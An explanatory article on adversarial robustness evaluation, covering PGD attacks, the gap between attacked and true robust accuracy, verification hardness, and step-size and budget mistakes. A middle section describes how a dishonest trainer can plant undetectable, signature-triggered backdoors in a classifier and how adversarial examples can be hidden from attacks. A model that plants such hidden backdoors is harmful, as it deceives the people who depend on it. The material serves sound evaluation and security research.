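# Does a small accuracy drop under a PGD attack show that a model is robust?

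## What does a PGD attack do, and what does the accuracy drop measure?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that searches for small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "truck". Researchers run PGD on a set of test inputs and measure the accuracy drop, which is the difference between the model's accuracy on the original inputs and its accuracy on the changed ones. When the drop is small, they often conclude that the model is robust. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the attack works and what the drop measures.

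### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists work from 2004 on linear spam filters among the early cases, which predate the name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and used an optimiser to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They found such a change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the changed images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

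Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues brought small networks to 0% accuracy with adversarial changes that had a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

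Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why direction matters so much. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the products, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so moving each by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, raises the total by about 96m. Random changes of the same size raise the total about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel. The argument is exact only for linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too. The attack they based on this conjecture worked on a wide variety of networks.

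Testing a model against such changes requires a threat model, which specifies the changes that count. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the setting where most researchers use PGD, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its weights (a "white-box" attack, as opposed to a "black-box" attack, where the attacker sees only outputs). The attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget.

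The inputs within that limit form the ε-ball around the original. Under this measure of distance, called the L∞ norm, the ball is a box, because each pixel can vary across its full interval regardless of the others. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) adopted this limit for its public ranking of robust models, on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the image's true class.

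The images in the box look much alike, but there are too many to test them all. If pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 allowed settings, and the number of allowed images runs to about 3,780 digits. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so an attack needs some way to direct its search.

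### One pixel through the PGD update

PGD takes its direction from the model's loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the correct class and high when it does not. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. (The name speaks of descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) At each step the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. The update is

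x(t+1) = clip( Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x(t), y) ) ) )

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y is its correct class, L is the loss and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, regardless of how strongly it affects the loss. The projection Π moves any value outside the ε-ball to the nearest allowed value. The clip keeps values within the range that a real image can have.

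With a budget of ε = 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can range from 92 to 108. With a step size of α = 2/255, each step changes it by at most 2.

1. The attack begins at a random point in the ball, which puts this pixel at 105, say.
2. The gradient at this pixel is positive, so the value rises by 2, to 107.
3. The gradient is positive again. The value rises to 109, which is out of bounds, and the projection returns it to 108.
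4. All the other pixels have moved in the meantime, and the gradient here is now negative. The value falls to 106.
5. The gradient turns positive once more, and the value goes back to 108.

A neighbouring pixel that starts at 252 could reach 260 under the budget alone, but the clip stops it at 255. The attack changes all 3,072 values together for T steps, and then the tester checks whether the model still gives the right class. Many testers also do several restarts, which repeat the run from other random points, and an image counts as broken if any run ends in a wrong answer.

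The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, is the one-step case. It starts from the original image and takes a single step of size ε, so the pixel in the example jumps from 100 straight to 92 or 108. With ε = 0.25, it gave one MNIST network an error rate of 89.4%. FGSM uses only the slope at the original image, so if the slope changes on the way to the edge of the box, the step can miss points where the loss is higher. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore repeated the step in small increments, moving each pixel by one unit out of 255 at a time and clipping after every move. Their method is PGD without the random start. They noted that none of their methods is guaranteed to produce a misclassified image. The same is true of PGD, which is a search and can fail to find one.

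### The case for PGD as a "universal" attack

The attack in its current form, along with the main argument for relying on it, comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote robust training as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that does the most harm, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights θ for which even that change does little harm. PGD is one way to approximate the inner maximum, and adversarial training uses the examples it produces to train a model that approaches the outer minimum.

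The loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks, and because PGD only moves uphill, it may stop on a low peak when there is a much higher one elsewhere in the box. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting PGD many times. In 20 runs from random points around the same image, the loss rose steadily, flattened after a small number of steps and ended at similar values. They then took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. It reached distinct peaks that were about as far apart as random points in the box, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers.

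They conjectured that, because 100,000 climbs all ended at about the same height, no other attack that relies on gradients alone (a "first-order" attack) would find significantly higher peaks. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order attack, and a model that withstands it would also withstand other first-order attacks.

The evidence is good within its limits, but the conjecture depends on several assumptions. It covers only attackers who use gradients, and Mądry and colleagues granted that there might be isolated peaks of much higher loss that gradient methods rarely reach. It also generalises from a few images and from networks they had trained themselves, either in the ordinary way or adversarially, whose gradients evidently led attacks to adversarial examples. The evidence doesn't cover networks with gradient masking, meaning gradients that do not lead an attack to the adversarial examples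 that exist.

Runs of the attack that reach similar losses can still have different outcomes. The adversarially trained MNIST network in the same paper kept 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40 steps, but 90.4% against 20 restarts of the same attack. So nearly 3% of the test images were classified correctly after one run but misclassified after another. If an image is close to the boundary between two classes, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the network's answer from right to wrong.

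PGD nevertheless became the usual test, and Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, still count it among the de facto methods in computer vision. It is popular partly because it defeats ordinary models so thoroughly. In their experiments, PGD with a budget of only 4/255 fooled an undefended network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after a median of three steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20 steps with three restarts against a small network that classified 91.61% of clothing images correctly. Under attack, it classified 0 out of 10,000 correctly. The question of what a small drop shows arises because some other models lose only a few points.

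### Four quantities, and a name that covers two of them

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has changed them.

Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after one PGD attack with a specific perturbation budget, step size, number of steps and number of restarts.

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. An input is excluded if the model misclassifies even one point in its ε-ball, whether or not any attack would find that point.

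The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy, in percentage points.

Researchers use the phrase "robust accuracy" for two of these quantities. In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues define it as the true accuracy over all allowed changes, as do Doldo and colleagues. Durgule defines it as accuracy under a fixed attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) likewise use it for the percentage of points where the attack found no adversarial example, although both also co-wrote *RobustBench*. In most results tables the phrase means attacked accuracy, because that is the quantity people can measure.

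The accuracy drop depends on the attack as well as the model. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, which are drops of 31.2, 37.3 and 41.5 points. Its true robust accuracy on those test images can be no higher than 45.8%, the lowest of the three scores. A reported drop is therefore incomplete without the attack's settings.

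*VanillaBench* (2026) covers robust CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracies from 82% to 94% and attacked accuracies from 27% to 64% at the usual budget, so each loses at least about 18 points. A new model that lost only two points would be either a remarkable advance or a sign that something went wrong in the test.

### Low starting points and small samples

Even with a perfect attack, a small drop can mislead, partly because the drop can't exceed the model's clean accuracy. A model with 20% clean accuracy can never drop by more than 20 points, however fragile it is. A model's accuracy floor is the lowest accuracy to which any attack could push it. For most undefended models the floor is zero, which is below chance, because the attacker knows the right answer and steers the model away from it. Durgule's network would have classified about 1,000 images correctly by guessing among ten classes,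 but under attack it got none right.

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% under attack and one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 5% both lose 15 points, but the second loses a much larger share of its correct answers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) measures this share with an attack success rate, which counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The rate is about 17% for the first model and 75% for the second.

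In the extreme case, a network is no better than chance even on clean images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image. On a test set with ten equally common classes, such a network's clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and true robust accuracy are all 10%. The network is useless as a classifier, but its accuracy drop is zero however strong the attack.

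The other reason is sampling error. Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so testers sometimes attack only a few hundred images. If the images are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on N images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). This formula works badly for counts close to zero, so the lower two rows of the table use Wilson's interval instead.

| Result | 95% interval, 500 images | 95% interval, 10,000 images |
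|---|---|---|
| Attacked accuracy of 80% | 76.5% to 83.5% | 79.2% to 80.8% |
| Drop of 2 points, same images before and after | 1.1 to 3.6 points | 1.7 to 2.3 points |
| No correct answer lost | 0 to 0.8 points | 0 to 0.04 points |

The margins in the middle row are narrower than one might expect because clean and attacked accuracy come from the same images, so the drop depends only on the answers the attack overturned (10 in the small sample, 200 in the large one). The margin widens if clean accuracy comes from the full test set and attacked accuracy from a subset of 500. A clean score of 82% and an attacked score of 80% then give a drop of 2 points, plus or minus about 3.5, which is compatible with anything from no drop to one of more than 5 points. A larger sample fixes only this problem, because the margin accounts for chance in the choice of images and not for a weak attack. Testing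 a weak attack on 10,000 images gives a very precise measurement of the model's accuracy under that attack, but not under stronger ones.

### What could explain a small drop

Suppose a model classifies 90% of 10,000 clean images correctly and PGD lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. The model started well above its floor, and the sample is large. The model may be robust, with hardly any adversarial examples within the budget. Or there may be many that PGD missed because the tester used too few steps, too few restarts or a badly chosen step size. Gradient masking may also have misdirected the search, in which case more steps of the same kind would not have helped. A tester can also make the drop small by choosing a budget so tight that the result is correct but of little interest. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, as when a model is somewhat robust and the attack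 is somewhat weak.

Intrinsic robustness here means high true robust accuracy under a stated threat model. Requiring high accuracy rules out a network that always gives the same answer. The claim must include the threat model because accuracy at one budget may be a poor guide to accuracy at another. One network that Durgule trained adversarially kept 72.98% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, a drop of 13 points, but only 8.35% at 0.2.

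## What follows when an attack fails?

A failed PGD attack shows only that the model was right on the versions of the image that the attack tried. Twenty restarts of 50 steps try only about a thousand of the allowed versions. A different attack might still fool the model on the same image, as Goodfellow pointed out in *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a report on a software library of attacks. A successful attack, by contrast, produces an adversarial example that the tester can confirm by running the model on it again.

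### Attacked accuracy as an upper bound

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. The model classifies 950 of them correctly, and PGD breaks 10 of those, so attacked accuracy is 94% and the drop is one point. For some of the 940 surviving images, no adversarial example exists within the budget. For the others one exists, but PGD missed it. Therefore

attacked accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of inputs whose adversarial examples the attack missed

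The missed share can't be negative, so attacked accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. PGD may have missed adversarial examples for any number of the 940 images, from none to all, so true robust accuracy on this test set could be anywhere from 0% to 94%.

An upper bound on robust accuracy is much more useful for showing that a model is weak than for showing that it is robust. If PGD had broken 900 images, true robust accuracy would be between 0% and 5%, which would be enough to call the model fragile without trying a better attack.

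The bound can be very loose. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with several established ones. Each established attack had at least one case where its estimate of robust accuracy was at least 50.4 points higher than the new attack's.

### Combining attacks image by image

Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them breaks it. Many papers instead list the error rate under each attack and treat the highest as the worst case, which can understate the error. Goodfellow gave an example with two test images. One attack breaks only the first image and another breaks only the second, so each produces an error rate of 50%. An attacker who can try both attacks will break both images, so the true error rate is 100%.

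The remedy, which Goodfellow called attack bundling, is to count an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose a second attack breaks 30 of the 950. If those 30 include the 10 that PGD broke, 920 images survive. If the two sets don't overlap, 910 survive. The combined bound is therefore between 91% and 92%, compared with 94% for PGD alone and 92% for the second attack alone. Adding an attack can only remove images from the surviving set, so even a poor attack cannot raise the bound.

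If each of 1,000 attacks breaks a different one of 1,000 images, each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 99.9%, but together they leave 0%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to compare attacks example by example rather than by their averages over the dataset.

Each restart counts as another attack on the same image. Croce and colleagues found one model whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran a black-box attack from 30 random starts instead of one. If a model's output is random, a change that fools it once may not do so again, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the change that works best on average over several calls to the model.

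If a tester could try every point in the ε-ball around each input, the attack's upper bound on robust accuracy would equal the true value. Nobody can try them all, so we need to know whether a more efficient search could find the exact value in a reasonable time.

### Why no efficient attack can close the gap in general

The best-known obstacle comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a study of networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The problem was to decide whether any input that meets one set of linear constraints produces an output that meets another set. Searching for an adversarial example is a problem of this form. The ε-ball limits each pixel value separately, which gives linear constraints on the input, and "the score for truck is at least as high as the score for cat" is a linear constraint on the outputs.

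Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. A proposed example is easy to check by running the network on it. But a fast method that always found one when it existed would also provide a fast way to solve every problem in NP, including many for which researchers have found no fast method in decades.

Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false terms, and the task is to set the variables so that every clause has at least one true term. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes, for each clause,

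y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If one is 1, y is 1. If all three are 1, the expression inside the maximum is −2, the ReLU turns it into 0, and y is again 1. The network then adds up the y values. With n clauses, the total reaches n only if every clause is satisfied, so finding an input that produces n means solving the puzzle.

The original proof by Katz and colleagues had two gaps. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the extra units meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also allow 0.5. The proof also didn't show that a solution can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired both gaps and proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

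An attack that always ran in polynomial time and found an adversarial example whenever one existed would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. The obvious exact method checks every combination of ReLU units being on or off, which means 2ⁿ cases for n units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with only 300. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that brute-force enumeration scales essentially as well as any method can with the number of inputs to the network.

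These results concern the worst case, but hardness doesn't always depend on precisely balanced weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows mathematically that some networks stay hard after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and bias, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems efficiently. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorems rule out an efficient attack that is guaranteed to work on every network, but PGD may still miss very little on the networks people actually train.

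### Adversarial examples that someone has hidden

Cryptography gives a more concrete example of a network on which every efficient attack fails. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last few digits of the requested amount.

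Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to an existing classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the altered classifier changes its answer. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original.

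Without the secret key, no efficient procedure, including PGD, can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even with the altered classifier's full code. If the original had 95% clean accuracy and no adversarial examples, the altered classifier would keep 95% accuracy under every efficient attack made without the key, even though its true robust accuracy would be 0%.

The construction assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is unproven, though much of cryptography depends on it. The example with 0% also needs a perfectly robust classifier to start from, which Goldwasser and colleagues present as an idealisation. With an ordinary classifier, PGD would find ordinary adversarial examples, so the model would look fragile.

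Someone who read the code might also notice the signature checker. A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer of random features. The proof for cosine units assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for ReLU units assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, and it is not yet known whether it extends to other popular training methods.

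In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) hid adversarial examples without cryptography. They wanted to test verifiers, programs that try to prove a network robust, so they needed networks with known flaws that attacks would not find. They generated random inputs with 10 to 75 values and randomly assigned each to one of two classes. For each of 26 small networks, they chose 10 inputs and planted an adversarial example near the edge of the ε-ball around each one.

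The training loss had two conflicting parts. One pushed the network to give the wrong answer at the planted point, but only by a slim margin, because a large margin made the point easier for attacks to find. The other, adversarial training, pushed the network to give the right answer wherever PGD searched. Zhou and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Of the 260 inputs with planted points, there were 206 on which none of these attacks made the network err. On those 206 inputs, accuracy under attack is 100%, but true robust accuracy is 0%.

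The planted points lie in very thin regions. In one network with a budget of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a version of the benchmark.

This is good evidence that a failed search doesn't prove a model is robust, even when the search used a lot of computation. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the networks are tiny and hiding the planted points was difficult. When Zhou and colleagues trained only against the latest PGD examples, as ordinary adversarial training does, without adding a stock of recent ones, none of the planted points stayed hidden in the networks they tested.

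### How much evidence a failed attack provides

A failed attack can still be evidence of robustness, even if it can't be proof. Its weight depends on how often the same attack fails on models that are not robust. Call a model robust if its true accuracy drop is small, say at most two points. Let p be the probability that it is robust before the test, and let m be the probability that the attack produces a small drop on a comparable model that is not robust. By Bayes' rule,

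probability of robustness after a small drop = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

A robust model always shows a small drop, because no attack can find adversarial examples that don't exist. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Probability of robustness before the test | After a small drop, if m = 1% | If m = 50% | If m = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 67% | 51% |
| 5% | 84% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

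When an attack fails, a sceptic's confidence that the model is robust can rise from 5% to 84% if the attack reliably breaks non-robust models, but barely changes if the attack usually fails on them.

Comparable models are hard to find. PGD's success against undefended networks is weak evidence of how well it works against a network whose defence disrupts its gradients. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solved this by building the comparison model from the one under test. For each test image, they sample some points well inside the ε-ball and others on its surface. They then replace the model's final layer with a new one trained to put the two groups in different classes, leaving the other layers unchanged. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every sampled point on the surface is an adversarial example.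 Finally, they run the original attack on this modified model and record how often it finds an adversarial example.

One published attack succeeded on only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the failure to layers that kept adjusting their internal statistics during the attack, which changed the model's behaviour while PGD was searching. After they froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found an adversarial example every time. The actual defence's accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. Before these changes, m must have been close to 100%, so the small drop was almost no evidence of robustness.

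A good score on this test is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 defences, but the other two evaluations were also flawed. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it at the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attack's score with a random search's score.

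An attack's misses tend to share a cause, so the 940 surviving images in the earlier example are not 940 separate pieces of evidence. If the attack had an independent 50% chance of missing each adversarial example, it would almost never miss hundreds in a row. But the unfrozen layers spoiled the search on nearly every image, and a larger test set would not have helped. For the same reason, a second attack adds little evidence if it depends on the same misleading gradients.

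The evidence also applies only to inputs like those in the test set. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones they expected to be easy to attack, and then trained a network adversarially. Among the images whose wrong labels the network learned, PGD changed 91.10% of the predictions to the true class. The ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%. The first rate counts restored true labels, while the second counts correct answers that the attack broke, so they measure different things. Still, the contrast suggests that an average over test images may not describe the most vulnerable inputs.

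For a model trained without a defence, p should be very low. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but does not penalise wrong answers on nearby images. Attacks by Szegedy and colleagues and by Durgule on undefended networks succeeded on every image the networks had classified correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite theorems that place random inputs close to the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, but "close" can still be much farther than a budget of 8/255 allows, so the experiments are the better reason for a low p. Deliberate defences have a poor record too. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that only a handful out of hundreds had held up, and they argue that testers should presume a defence is not robust until evidence shows otherwise.

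PGD breaks undefended networks almost every time when it runs properly, but m also includes runs that contain a mistake, so it may not be tiny even for these networks. If 5% of evaluations have a bug that hides the adversarial examples, and p is 0.1%, then an undefended model that shows a small drop has only about a 2% chance of being robust, so the tester should look for a bug first.

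## How do the perturbation budget, step size and number of steps set the attack's strength?

The perturbation budget ε fixes which changes to the input count, so it is part of the robustness claim being tested. The step size α, the number of steps T and the number of restarts only determine how well the attack searches the ε-ball. A small accuracy drop at a tiny ε can be accurate but show little about robustness to larger changes. At any ε, a poor search can miss adversarial examples and make the measured drop smaller than the true one.

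### The budget as part of the claim

Every network is robust at a small enough budget. If a network classifies an image correctly, and the image isn't exactly on the boundary between two classes, the network's answer stays the same throughout some box around the image, though the box may be tiny.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used the iterated form of FGSM to find the smallest budget that fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on each image. The median was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half of one brightness level out of 255. A test at a quarter of that budget would probably leave most of the network's correct answers intact. That small drop would not show that the network is robust, because the same attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

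The ranking of two models can also depend on the budget. Dong and colleagues compared a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues with one trained by a variant called TRADES. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the TRADES network had 56.8% accuracy under the iterated attack and the Mądry network had 48.3%. The TRADES network was still ahead at 0.05 but had fallen behind at 0.15.

For this reason they recommend plotting accuracy against ε instead of reporting it at a single point. True robust accuracy never rises as ε grows, because a larger box contains every image in the smaller one. It can fall steeply, as it did for Durgule's adversarially trained network between budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. To draw the curve with PGD, a tester must run the attack again at each budget. Croce and Hein (2020) avoided this in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary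 Attack* by using an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The sizes of those changes give the whole curve in one run.

A mistake in the units can change the budget without anyone noticing. The same MNIST budget is 0.3 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 76.5 when they run from 0 to 255. If a tester enters 0.031, meaning 8/255, but the program stores pixels from 0 to 255, the attack can change each pixel by only about a thirtieth of one brightness level, and accuracy will barely change. If the tester enters 8 where the program expects values from 0 to 1, the attack can replace the image with any other image, so accuracy collapses and somebody looks for the bug. The first mistake is much more likely to go unnoticed because it makes the model look robust.

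The same problem is harder to notice when the inputs are standardised. Many programs subtract the mean from each feature and divide by its standard deviation before passing the data to the model. If the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 0.031 in standardised units is about 0.008 in the original ones, or 2/255 instead of the intended 8/255. To keep the budget at 8/255, the tester has to divide it by 0.25 too, which gives about 0.125 in standardised units.

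Outside image classification, a budget can be hard to interpret. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, standardised the features of network-traffic records and allowed each feature to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Such a change might be a plausible amount of padding for a byte count, but it can turn the number that stands for a protocol into a value between two protocols. They acknowledge that the attack can create records that no real traffic could produce, so accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is measured against a somewhat artificial attacker.

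### How far the attack can travel

PGD moves each feature by at most α per step, so after T steps a feature can be no farther than αT from where it started. An attack that begins at the original input can therefore use its whole budget only if

αT ≥ ε

If αT is smaller than the budget ε, part of the budget goes unused. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 0.5/255, no pixel can move by more than 5/255, so the projection never changes the image and the attack is identical to one with a budget of 5/255. A tester who reports the result as accuracy at 8/255 has actually measured accuracy at 5/255. Raising the budget to 16/255 without changing the steps would produce the same images, so a plot of accuracy against ε would be flat from 5/255 onwards.

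Setting αT equal to ε only just meets this reach condition. A pixel gets to the edge of its range only if all its steps go the same way, and its gradient can change sign as other pixels move. With ten steps of ε/10, one step in the wrong direction leaves the pixel at 0.8ε, and two leave it at 0.6ε.

A random start requires a larger αT, at least 2ε, to guarantee that the attack can reach every point in the box, because a feature may start at one edge of its range and have to move to the other. If αT is only ε and the gradient always points the same way, features that start in the half of their range nearer the target edge will reach it, while the rest will stop short, with an average perturbation of 0.5ε. The average over all features is then 0.75ε.

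The MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues takes 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget (ε) of 0.3, so its steps add up to 1.33ε. This is enough to reach any point within the budget from the original image, but not always from a random start.

An attack that can't reach most of the box is poor evidence for a claim about the whole box. It can still succeed when the condition isn't met, because some adversarial examples are close to the original. An attack that meets the condition may still be weak if the gradients lead it in the wrong direction.

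### Ten short steps on network traffic

Rajhans and Khawarev attacked small neural networks trained on two security datasets, one of network traffic and one of phishing web addresses. On both, ten-step PGD did less damage than a single FGSM step, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. They suspected that the step size was the cause and tested five values.

They measured the damage with a Robustness Index, which is the model's accuracy averaged over ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30. A higher index means that the attack did less harm. The table gives their results for UNSW-NB15, the network-traffic dataset. The two middle columns show the reach condition applied to their settings.

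| Attack | Farthest a feature can move | Non-zero budgets fully within reach | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the whole budget | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

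PGD overtook FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 and 0.10, the two settings where ten steps can cross the largest budget. Those two results differ by only 0.005, as one would expect once the steps can cross the budget, and the difference may mean nothing because these are single runs. But the index falls by 0.102 from the smallest step size to the largest, although the model and the budgets stay the same.

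Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the result to clipping. They argue that at small budgets the projection keeps clipping PGD's steps, so the attack never reaches the edge of the budget, which FGSM reaches in one step. They write that at a budget of 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget and PGD recovers its strength.

But ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10, a third of that budget. Clipping moves a feature that overshoots the edge back to the edge, so it isn't an obstacle. If it were, longer steps would overshoot more and weaken the attack, but in their own results longer steps made it stronger. The reach condition fits the data better. It also implies that the attack is weak at large budgets rather than small ones, because ten steps of 0.01 can't reach the edge of any budget above 0.10.

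They also describe the effect as specific to standardised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to pixels. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01 on MNIST. Those values were adequate with their 40 steps but are not with ten, which can move a pixel at most 0.1 from its starting value.

They advise setting the step size α to ε/T separately for each budget ε. This is much better than a fixed step size of 0.01 because the attack can then just reach the edge of the allowed region at every budget, but only if every step goes in the same direction.

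### Brain scans and a longer reach

Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used both this rule and a more generous one in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*. They trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI scans, then attacked the networks with a budget of 0.03. One version of PGD took 10 steps of 0.003 from a random start, so αT equalled ε. Another took 20 steps of 0.0075, so αT was five times ε.

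The effect of the longer attack varied between networks. On small images without data augmentation, BrainNet's lowest accuracy in the black-box tests fell from 64.31% under the shorter attack to 58.36% under the longer one. The lowest accuracy of Dilation3, a network with more widely spaced filters, fell only from 61.09% to 60.35%.

Both changes are in the direction that the reach condition predicts, but the evidence is modest. The step size and the number of steps changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. These were also transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. A better search on the first network doesn't necessarily do more harm to the second. The network whose examples hurt BrainNet most also differed between the two tests.

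### Steps that are too long

Large steps can also weaken the attack by overshooting the point where the loss is highest. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has the value 103, and the attack changes the pixel by 4 at each step. From 101 it moves to 105, where the gradient is negative, so it moves back to 101. It can alternate between these two values forever, never getting closer than 2 to the best value. With steps of 1, it would have gone from 101 to 103 in two steps.

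Doldo and colleagues studied these loops in detail. Fixed-step PGD has no memory, so its next move depends only on where it is. If it returns to a point that it has already visited, it will see the same gradient, make the same move and repeat the whole sequence. Any number of further steps will add nothing. (The argument requires a model whose output isn't random.)

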